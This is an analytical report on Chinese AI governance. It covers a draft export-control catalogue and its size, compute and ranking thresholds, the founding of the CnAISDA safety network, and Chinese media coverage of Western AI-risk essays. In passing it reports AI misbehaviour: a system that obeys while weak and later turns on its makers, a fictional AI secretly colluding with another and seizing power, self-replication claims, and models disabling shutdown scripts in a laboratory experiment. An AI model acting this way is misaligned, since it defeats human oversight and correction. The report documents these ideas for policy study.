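The ranking test is the hardest to predict. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests it receives worldwide, its safety, its training efficiency or "other" measures. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and different rankings often disagree. National Law Review adds that the test uses the ranking at the time of export. A model could therefore be unrestricted when a company signs a contract but need a licence by the delivery date.

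### Two models put to the tests

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test, and its training data and ranking don't matter. Moonshot has already published the weights, so they would stay outside the controls, but the controls would cover any training code or intermediate versions it kept private. If Moonshot's next model were as large, its first release would need an automatic licence, and selling the unpublished weights to a foreign company would need an ordinary licence.

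A smaller model shows how the other tests work. Suppose that a company trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Like many Chinese models, it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each token, in this case 50 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

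6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a tenth of the computing threshold, and the model has half the parameters needed for the size test. The model could fall under this part of the draft only if the company used important data or the model ranked in the top ten. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the same calculation would give 1.8 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold. Developers short of chips favour the mixture-of-experts design because it saves so much computation, so a computing threshold tends to miss their models.

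Real Chinese models follow this pattern. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The size test will probably cover more models soon. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

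### Assets, misuse or both

Much of the draft is best explained as an effort to protect valuable technology. The ministries put AI on the same list as solar manufacturing and gene therapy, two other fields in which Chinese companies have become highly competitive. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that this was "more than routine maintenance". A commentary in HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, describes the listed technologies as strategic assets that China can now use as leverage against American restrictions on semiconductors. That is an outsider's interpretation, but China's recent use of the catalogue for rare earths and magnets that other countries struggle to replace supports it.

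The ranking test provides more direct evidence. A model's popularity and training efficiency indicate its commercial value far better than its danger. A model could even be restricted because it ranked among the world's safest. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but outdated software for writing malicious code can still do damage.

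The ministry itself gives more weight to misuse. It warns that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and says that the restrictions will help keep AI under human control. The bans on such code fit this explanation well. The exemption for online access fits it at least partly, because a company that runs the model itself can refuse dangerous requests or block a user, but it can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

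The draft offers a first open release an automatic licence but requires an ordinary one for a sale to a known customer. A government concerned mainly with misuse would probably examine the open release more strictly, given the risks of open weights that TC260 had described a month earlier. The draft's approach makes sense if the aim is to keep the benefits of open-source development while stopping foreign companies from acquiring unpublished technology.

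The ministry's language on loss of control is also weaker evidence than it looks. When the ministry first mentions preventing *shikong* (loss of control) in its Q&A, it is referring to AI, biopharmaceuticals and solar power together. It does later mention the risk of AI getting out of control and offer to discuss it with other countries. That offer came three weeks after China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI.

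ChinaTalk concludes that both motives are present. It places large models, chip design, memory and computing clusters mainly under intellectual property, and training data, cyber capabilities and minority-language technology mainly under state security. Agents fall in between, as do tools for detecting AI-generated content. It quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi treated protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, so officials may not see two separate goals. This combined reading fits the draft best, although for large models the evidence of asset protection is much stronger.

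### A borrowed number

The figure of 10²⁶ operations almost certainly came from the United States. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order on AI, and it reappeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export controls issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May. California's AI safety law uses it too. The Chinese ministry says it consulted international practice. It had easy access to the American framework, because a ministry website carries a translation by the Chinese think tank CCID, dated 19 May 2025. The translators hoped it would help relevant government departments.

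The computing threshold meets the hardest test of foreign influence better than most of the examples in earlier Chinese rules, because an agency that wanted to restrict China's strongest models had no need for a threshold that none of them had reached. The two criteria that do affect current models, size and ranking, have no equivalent in the American framework, and the size criterion suits the way Chinese companies build models. Beijing may have included the computing threshold to prepare for larger training runs, or to make its controls look like those of other countries.

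The implications for outside safety advocates are less clear. In California, the number helps decide which developers must plan for catastrophic risks, which is close to the advocates' own purpose. But CCID translated the Diffusion Framework, which used the number to help keep advanced American models away from countries such as China. If the advocates' ideas reached the Chinese draft, they probably did so through an American trade restriction. The draft also changes the American approach, which controlled only closed weights, by covering both open and closed models and making licensing easier for open ones.

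### Whether a crackdown is coming

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, has warned against predicting a crackdown, and the draft gives little reason to expect one. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. Foreign customers can keep using Chinese models online, existing open models are exempt, and new ones should get automatic licences. Even in July, when officials were still considering stricter options, Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear.

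Companies had also made their case before the public consultation began. The ministry says it listened to the main companies while preparing the draft, which may explain why the controls are milder than some of the ideas reported in the summer. In 2023, by contrast, the CAC published a strict draft on generative AI and later softened it.

Still, an automatic licence gives the government a procedure it could tighten later without changing the thresholds. Until now, a company could publish its weights without asking the commerce ministry. Under the new system, it would have to apply each time it released a restricted model. The ministry has not explained when it could refuse or delay an application, and even a short delay could matter to companies that compete by releasing models quickly.

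The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have come out since. An article that Jincheng Tongda & Neal published two days later still describes the list as a draft, although it relies on documents from mid-October. The registration duty remains in force until the ministries finish, so the ministries can collect information on companies' exports before deciding which ones to restrict.

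## The Chinese scientists who founded an AI safety association

The figure of 10²⁶ operations probably reached Beijing through American trade policy. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, has a much more direct connection to outside safety advocates. Several of its founders had written papers or signed public statements with foreign scientists who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. But researchers in China had begun writing about that possibility before most of these contacts.

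### An article that drew on Bostrom

In June 2021 a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Liu Yuqing and six colleagues. Its best-known authors were Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directed a major AI laboratory, and Huang Tiejun, a specialist in brain-like computers.

Much of the argument comes from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than people. Liu and colleagues adopt Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", the point at which a system that obeyed people while it was weak may stop doing so. They also list his four ways of giving such a system safe motives:

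- state its rules or goals directly;
- limit its ambitions;
- start with an agent that already has good motives and make it more intelligent;
- give it a procedure for working out its own standards.

They repeat some of his objections too. A machine told to keep people smiling, for example, might simply stimulate their facial muscles.

The closest borrowing is in the article's conclusion, which says that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. It says people should therefore set the explosion's initial conditions to get the outcome they want, or at least one they can accept. This is nearly a paraphrase of a passage in Bostrom's book, although the article does not cite him there.

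Other foreign safety work plays a smaller part. *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, is the source of an image of AI as a rising sea that gradually covers human skills. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is the only technical paper on AI safety cited, and it gets a single sentence.

Liu and colleagues changed both the explanation of the danger and the remedies. They list "autonomous consciousness" as one of three sources of danger, along with opaque models and unreliable software and hardware, whereas Bostrom's argument does not depend on machines being conscious. They expect general AI to run on brain-like computers, which are Huang's field. To control it, they propose fixed rules for individual actions and "trusted computing", a defence against malicious code that checks whether a computer is behaving as expected. They also want common standards for model designs, training methods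 and datasets, partly so that chips can speed up training. They want the whole world to pool its scientific strength to advance the technology, and they never suggest slowing down.

That position came out of an argument within China. In 2018 the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua wrote that mainstream researchers were not pursuing general AI, and advised them not to start. Huang replied in the next issue of the same magazine that the evolution of intelligence could not be stopped. Three years later, he and his co-authors complained that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and gave little attention to keeping general AI safe.

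The article had some official standing, because the Academy of Engineering funded it through an advisory project on AI. Gao also sits on several high-level government advisory bodies, and as of August 2024 he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, according to Sheehan. But that session was in 2018, before the article, so it does not show that Gao warned the leadership about an intelligence explosion. No public document shows that an official acted on the article. By July 2024 Gao was describing general AI as a distant possibility.

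### Joint statements and the Bletchley summit

The association's most prominent founders were Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and spent thirty years at American universities before joining Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Xue, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and chaired the committee that produced the 2021 ethical norms. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

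The founders do not all hold the same views. Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and would be eliminated if they did nothing. At the same conference, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab proposed a "45-degree line", with safety improving as fast as capability. Fu is closer to the government's position on openness. When she announced CnAISDA in a newspaper article, she disagreed with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio about the danger of open models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

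Their public contacts with foreign advocates increased in 2023. In May, Zeng and other Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Yao and Xue co-wrote the paper on extreme risks with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

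Later that month, Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These are Track 2 talks, in which participants do not formally represent their governments, and Yao is one of the main conveners. Participants at the first meeting called for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI. Those at the second, held in Beijing in March 2024, issued a statement recommending red lines for AI developers. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the statement, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The dialogue may have encouraged Zhipu to sign, but the start-up had ambitions abroad and therefore also had commercial reasons to appear beside the leading American developers.

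These documents prove that Yao and foreigners were in contact and agreed publicly, but they do not show that foreigners gave him his concerns. He had already been raising AI safety in talks since about 2020, and he had spent three decades in the United States, so his views may be as much American as Chinese in origin. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he spoke about AI safety more often and more urgently.

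The British government gave these scientists an official forum when it invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* recounts that a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics there, despite fierce opposition to China's participation. Beijing signed the summit's declaration for mixed reasons. Britain and the United States also announced the first government AI safety institutes at the summit, which were to test advanced models. Singer and colleagues report that this made some of China's leading AI thinkers want a Chinese counterpart.

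In June 2024 Max Tegmark, an outside advocate whose Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter calling for a pause, spoke about AI safety at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. According to Singer and colleagues, there had been no immediate sign before this that China might set one up. Tegmark can hardly have given the panellists the idea, since the British and American institutes were already well known, but he helped bring it into public discussion in Beijing.

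### The scientists and the party's decision

A month later, the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The scientists' warnings may have led to this, since their joint statements had been circulating since 2023, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Yao's speech in Shanghai probably came too late to matter, because the party leadership takes months to draft a document of this kind.

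The scientists' access to the leadership is well documented. Xue and Gao advised the government, and Xi had sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Any influence they had on the clause is inferred, because no published record shows that any of them proposed it, commented on a draft or discussed it with a drafter. A senior official in Jiangsu Province wrote the *People's Daily* article that linked the clause to the most advanced models, and may have been giving a personal interpretation. The party also had an obvious domestic reason to add AI to a list of threats to public safety, as the technology was spreading quickly and the leadership already worried about cybersecurity.

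There is clearer evidence that the decision affected the scientists' plans than that they influenced the decision. Some people took it as a sign that the top leadership might support work on frontier safety, although it did not mention an institute. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for that role.

### One network for all the candidates

Zeng was among the first to act. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed an audience at the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The second name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name, so that name existed at least five months before the launch.

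In the end, no single group won, and the founders linked eight existing institutions in a network, as Canada, France and India had done with theirs. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists the members.

| Founding member | Connection with AI safety |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Employs Yao, Xue and Fu; provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number |
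| Peking University | Gao Wen's university |
| BAAI | Hosted forums with foreign safety researchers in 2023 and 2024 |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Produces much of China's technical safety research |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Co-hosted the launch in Paris |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's institute |
| CAICT | Tests models and writes policy reports for the industry ministry |
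| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Supports industry bodies under the industry ministry; had little earlier role in international AI policy |

CnAISDA's relationship with the government is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, but no ministry has publicly taken responsibility for it. Singer and colleagues find Fu's claim credible and think the NDRC may have been the sponsor. Two of the members work under the industry ministry. CCID, which mainly promotes industry, may have been included to balance the members most concerned with safety.

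The association also lacks the means to do what the British institute does. Britain gave its institute about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. It could draw on its members' laboratories, but it had no central laboratory for testing models and no power to demand access to the models.

### Why the government backed it

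Singer and colleagues conclude that the government supported CnAISDA mainly so that China could take part in international discussions. By early 2025, ten jurisdictions had safety institutes or something similar, and China had no official counterpart to send to their meetings. The association's design suits this purpose. It debuted abroad, its website was apparently only in English, and it imposed no duties on Chinese developers at a time when the leadership wanted AI to boost the economy. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

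The founding document is harder to explain by diplomacy alone. It discusses AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and calls for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. France and India announced their own networks that January without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so China could have joined the discussions with a much milder document. The emphasis on extreme risks probably came from the scientists, and it is the best evidence in this case that ideas they shared with foreign advocates affected a Chinese institution.

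That evidence is slightly weaker in the Chinese version. The English version calls on countries and scientists to set "early warning thresholds" for the most dangerous systems, a phrase similar to language in Western AI companies' safety plans. The Chinese version calls only for early warning, without mentioning thresholds. Both versions also make the United Nations the central forum, which is Beijing's usual preference.

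The two explanations are compatible. Officials could have approved a network because they wanted representation abroad, and left its subject to experts who wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Singer and colleagues also suggest that a 2025 speech by Xi may show the group's influence on the leadership, but this is a guess based on the similarity of the ideas. Their research also relied partly on dozens of interviews, and people who helped build an institution have reasons to think it influential.

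### What has followed from it

CnAISDA's members have done most of the practical work. CAICT and an industry alliance under the industry ministry produced a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues count this as a victory for the policy entrepreneurs. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the international commitments at the time of the Paris summit. The industry alliance also led the 2026 commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

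The companies that signed in Seoul agreed to publish frameworks stating what level of risk would make them act. The Chinese signatories still had not done so by the summer of 2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American podcast Cognitive Revolution. Its host, Nathan Labenz, who had just spent two weeks in China, suspects that both companies and officials consider setting standards the government's job.

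Members have also continued to test models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of assessments in 2026. Yao's team at Tsinghua has been developing benchmarks and automated tests for frontier models. But members' priorities differ. Nine months after CnAISDA's founding document warned of existential risks, CAICT ranked loss of control over general AI a medium-to-low priority.

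Singer and colleagues had proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early measure of CnAISDA's influence within China, based on how seriously top leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, which also produced a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event says it was unclear how they would be carried out. The conference gave CnAISDA a prominent platform but no visible new power over developers.

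At the 2026 conference it held a closed-door evening meeting with more than 70 participants, including delegates from Britain, the United States and India and officials from foreign embassies. Yao named misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a scale for rating how well developers manage safety. Participants also discussed the proper role of safety institutes, which suggests the question remained open seventeen months after the launch. The hosts' account mentions no agreement to test models together or recognise each other's results.

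Other visitors to the 2026 conference were less impressed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators still cared more about content than about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Several people also said that American limits on computing power left laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Two months later, however, TC260 gave loss of control much more attention in the third version of its framework.

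The members' other positions may therefore matter more than the association. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory belongs to CnAISDA, chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards. If Chinese developers ever have to test for loss of control, the requirement is more likely to come from a standards group like that one than from CnAISDA, a network with no budget.

### Concordia AI and the size of the field

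Much of what English-speaking readers know about these scientists comes from Concordia AI, which publishes a newsletter and longer reports and organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Its forum at the 2026 World AI Conference included Bengio, Zhou and Xue. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia, helped write the first *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned from Bengio. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng as a contributor.

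Concordia does not appear to disclose its funders, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Foreign funding would be another way for advocates abroad to support the discussion in China, while Chinese funding would suggest domestic demand. The people who study the field are also closely connected with it. Scott Singer, the lead author of the Carnegie study, is listed as a contributor to the same 2026 international report as Ng. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent observers, though the connection does not make either source unreliable.

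Concordia also evaluates models itself, through a risk monitoring platform it started in 2025. The platform began with models from 15 developers around the world and tested them for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Three months later it found that several models had crossed a key risk threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

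Its research counts show how quickly the field has grown. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, and that 11 groups wrote a substantial share of them. The 2026 edition, published that July with a searchable database, covers the year to June 2026. Labenz uses the database to put the current rate at 50 to 60 papers a month, up from a couple a month in 2023. His own rough estimate for the United States and other English-speaking countries is between 50 and a few hundred. These figures depend on which papers count as frontier safety research, and they do not measure quality.

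Foreign influence is easier to see in this research than in any Chinese regulation. Nine months after the Beijing dialogue on red lines, Chinese researchers published a paper claiming that existing AI systems had crossed the "self-replicating red line". Another paper, with Zhou as senior author, cites a Western research programme on guaranteed-safe AI in its opening paragraph. When Tsinghua launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers named similar centres in Berkeley and London as models, and researchers cited American and British safety groups on their slides. Almost all of this work is done in universities and state-backed laboratories, since China has few independent nonprofits like those that built the field in the West.

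Labenz reports that only five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Labenz, whose podcast is sponsored by Anthropic, also says that Concordia's data and jailbreak tests by the American group FAR.AI both show weaker safeguards in Chinese models than in those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks most of the gap disappears if those two companies are excluded. Chinese companies also send unpublished assessments to the CAC, but these focus mainly on content, so they are a poor substitute for public tests of whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developers' control.

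## How Chinese media cover Western essays on AI risk

Hundreds of thousands of people in China read foreign essays on AI risk, because Chinese technology websites summarise them within days. Far fewer attend dialogues with foreign scientists. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Calvin Duff (2026) examined this coverage and concluded that Western writers affect Chinese discussions of AI safety more than they may think. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese, did the research as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. The online magazine AI Frontiers published the results in May 2026. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, suggested and supervised the project.

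### Four essays and 61 sources

Duff collected 61 primary sources from mainland China, including news articles, WeChat posts and forum threads. They discuss four essays whose authors all expect superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Estimated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) | The United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
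| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) | States may deter one another from developing superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Probably over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei, 2026) | Powerful AI brings grave risks, and there are ways to defend against them | Over 20 | Probably over 1 million |

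The best articles came from AI Era and Synced, two WeChat accounts that each have millions of followers. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views and threads on "AI 2027" nearly 200,000. Only six sources had more than 100,000 views. State-affiliated organisations showed less interest, though The Paper, a state-run news site, covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

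These audiences are large for long essays about a speculative danger, but not by the standards of the Chinese internet. Posts about the state security ministry's OpenClaw manual drew a similar number of views on a single social network. Some of the interest also had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money.

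Duff classed 85 percent of the sources, or about 52, as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. He describes the coverage overall as serious and sympathetic. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of American controls on chip exports to China. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels have already gone over a cliff.

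Neutral coverage is weaker evidence of sympathy than Duff suggests. Writers who summarise an essay within a day have little time to form an opinion, and some sites copy from others. An earlier study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, found several Chinese posts that gave the same wrong length for the report, 76 pages instead of 71. Duff's 61 sources therefore probably contain fewer than 61 independent judgements. The LessWrong study covered only nine items, mostly from the first four days, but found a more mixed reception. Some Chinese writers took "AI 2027" as a serious forecast, while others called it scaremongering or "semi-science fiction".

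### What editors took out

All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, usually in passing. It came up in 60 percent of the sources on "AI 2027" (roughly 12 articles) and 18 percent of those on Amodei's essay (roughly four), with just over 20 sources on each.

AI Era's article on "AI 2027", published less than a day after the original, cut China from the timeline entirely. In the original, Chinese spies steal an American company's model, and a Chinese AI later betrays its creators by negotiating secretly with an American one. AI Era's timeline begins with the world's most expensive AI in late 2025. By December 2027, an AI is consolidating its power and people have a few months left to control their own future. Sina Finance and The Paper both republished AI Era's version.

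The financial news service Wall Street News cut much less. It published a nearly complete translation of "The Adolescence of Technology", including Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm kept a similar passage in its translation but replaced the party's name with "large state entities".

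Direct instructions from the state are the least likely explanation. The English originals of all four essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, even though "AI 2027" includes a coup against the party. Some Chinese writers left the sensitive parts in. A post on the programming site Juejin covered the theft of the model and even Taiwan, under a title that called the report science fiction. The post had only 24 views two weeks later. An official order would probably have produced more uniform coverage. Still, the authorities don't publish their instructions to editors, so they may have given some to the largest outlets.

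Duff also suggests that editors thought their readers cared more about new technology than about geopolitics. This could explain why "Superintelligence Strategy", which is mostly about deterrence, attracted only six articles, but not why Wall Street News translated almost an entire essay and removed one paragraph. Readers of the original "AI 2027" were also clearly interested in how it portrayed China. On Zhihu, where many people seem to have read the English text, users repeatedly complained of anti-China bias.

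Self-censorship is the most plausible explanation for the cuts, and both studies describe it as likely. A writer who repeats a foreigner's attack on the party risks losing their account or worse, and can avoid that risk by deleting a few sentences. The state is still responsible in a sense, because writers cut what they guess it would punish.

The cuts also make the 85 percent figure harder to interpret. Editors removed the passages most likely to anger Chinese readers, which means many readers were responding to a milder essay than the one Amodei or Kokotajlo wrote. The cuts may have helped the warnings about loss of control spread, because editors could publish them without also publishing an attack on China.

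### Two Chinese scientists on Capitol Hill

Chinese editors had less to remove from a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined online from China.

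Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* transcribes what they said. Zeng agreed with Sanders that AI could escape human control with disastrous results. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had supported a statement against building superintelligence because nobody has a practical way to keep it safe. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI to be completely safe, and cited the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found in mathematics. But he disagreed with Krueger's more pessimistic view of the future. He thought a superintelligence might learn compassion for weaker beings if people first treated other animals better.

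Xue focused on institutions. He said that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented, and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He also rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China, because an invention elsewhere could overturn both countries' positions. He proposed that they work together on safety standards and on giving poorer countries access to AI.

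Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised the invitation to Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

Duff found a high-profile Chinese commentary on the panel, which several websites republished. It stressed Sanders's fears for human survival and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Xue's institute published an account headlined *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). This coverage shows that Chinese outlets can discuss human extinction openly. It is weaker evidence that they find the danger convincing, because the event also suited Beijing's preferred message. An American senator called for cooperation, and a Chinese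 professor told an American audience that there was no race.

Chinese readers could also get this warning from sources other than the American senator. On 4 July, the news site Guancha (2026) reported on Zeng's speech in Beijing and wrote in its headline that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed.

### Fear as a sales technique

Coverage increased in September 2026, when Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill everyone and Amodei called for slower development. The *Global Times*, a nationalist party newspaper, reported the employees' warnings without arguing against them, and Guangming Online, another state outlet, republished the report. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report's opening.

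Other Chinese writers treated the warnings as a product of Silicon Valley. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report by Lily Kuo, says many people in China see them as remote and distinctly Western. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish summary of the same report, adds that Chinese media accused American companies of "fear marketing" to protect their position. More suspicious commentators saw the warnings as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from overtaking American ones. A Chinese blogger compared the warnings to *Frankenstein* and said Chinese culture had no such tradition of storytelling. Jie Cai, who until recently studied AI safety at Tsinghua, said most people in the field in China dismiss the possibility of losing control of AI.

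Cai's description of the field is useful evidence, but the blogger's appeal to culture explains little. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi grew up in Chinese-speaking societies and warn of extinction, while in the United States, President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismiss these warnings.

*U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) makes a more detailed case about money and power, arguing that the quarrel between optimists and pessimists hides a contest over who defines danger. The companies that build AI also interpret its risks and help design their own supervision. Six days after Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Zhou also points out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021,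 and that Moskovitz's fortune supports a large funder of AI safety research.

These are reasonable questions about conflicts of interest, though they don't settle whether the danger is real. Zhou applies the same test to Huang, who has accused others of manufacturing a problem to create demand, though his own company earned $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter. Zhou's account of the funding begins with the work of an American writer, Kevin Bass, so even this criticism of Western ideas draws on a Western source. Zhou's piece is weak evidence of opinion in China because it appeared in an English-language newsletter.

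In *“AI可能毁灭人类”喊到安理会上，若真发生会多恐怖？*, Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the *Global Times*, wrote for a much wider Chinese audience. He began by doubting that AI could kill everyone, reasoning that it would need a virus that people could not resist and human accomplices to make it. But he found it unsettling that the people closest to the technology seemed to be the most worried. He concluded that Amodei's warning might deserve more serious attention, because if Amodei was wrong, companies would lose some time and quick profits by heeding him, but if he was right, humanity might not get a chance to regret ignoring him.

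Hu then criticised Amodei for warning all of humanity while asking Washington to keep advanced chips from China. He added that any disaster would probably start in the United States. His article suggests that Duff's figure for mentions of competition reflects something narrower than a ban on the subject. Hu could discuss the rivalry openly, probably because he blamed the United States for it.

### From readers to regulators

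Duff's argument that the coverage influences policy depends on Sheehan's finding that Chinese experts and journalists carry foreign ideas into rule-making. Duff adds that writers at outlets such as AI Era may influence policymakers and important employees at AI companies, for example by persuading them that AI could soon be hard to control. He also expects talks between Chinese and foreign experts to move faster because participants will already know the basic arguments.

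Sheehan's evidence comes from the early rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and binding rules have no comparable history of addressing catastrophic risk. Even the 2021 article by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues has no documented effect on policy, and a WeChat summary of a Western essay is further removed from policymakers.

The study did not measure whether officials read the essays, whether policy documents cited them or whether anyone changed their mind. Duff takes the growing number of articles as a sign of rising interest in advanced AI, but four essays by different authors on different subjects cannot establish a trend. Officials' later writing offers little evidence that the essays changed their priorities. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that state security minister Chen Yixin's September article put threats to social stability first and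 did not mention human extinction. By then, "AI 2027" had been circulating in China for 17 months.

Duff's theory would have better support if a policy text repeated a scenario or phrase found only in one of the essays, preferably in the wording of a Chinese translation, or if drafters told an interviewer that they had read one, as advisers told Sheehan about the article on delivery riders. The closest example so far is the description of models disabling their shutdown scripts in TC260's third framework, but its foreign source was a laboratory experiment, not an essay. Influence on companies may be easier to find, because AI Era and Synced write for people who work in the industry. A survey of developers at DeepSeek or Moonshot could ask what they had read and whether it affected their work.

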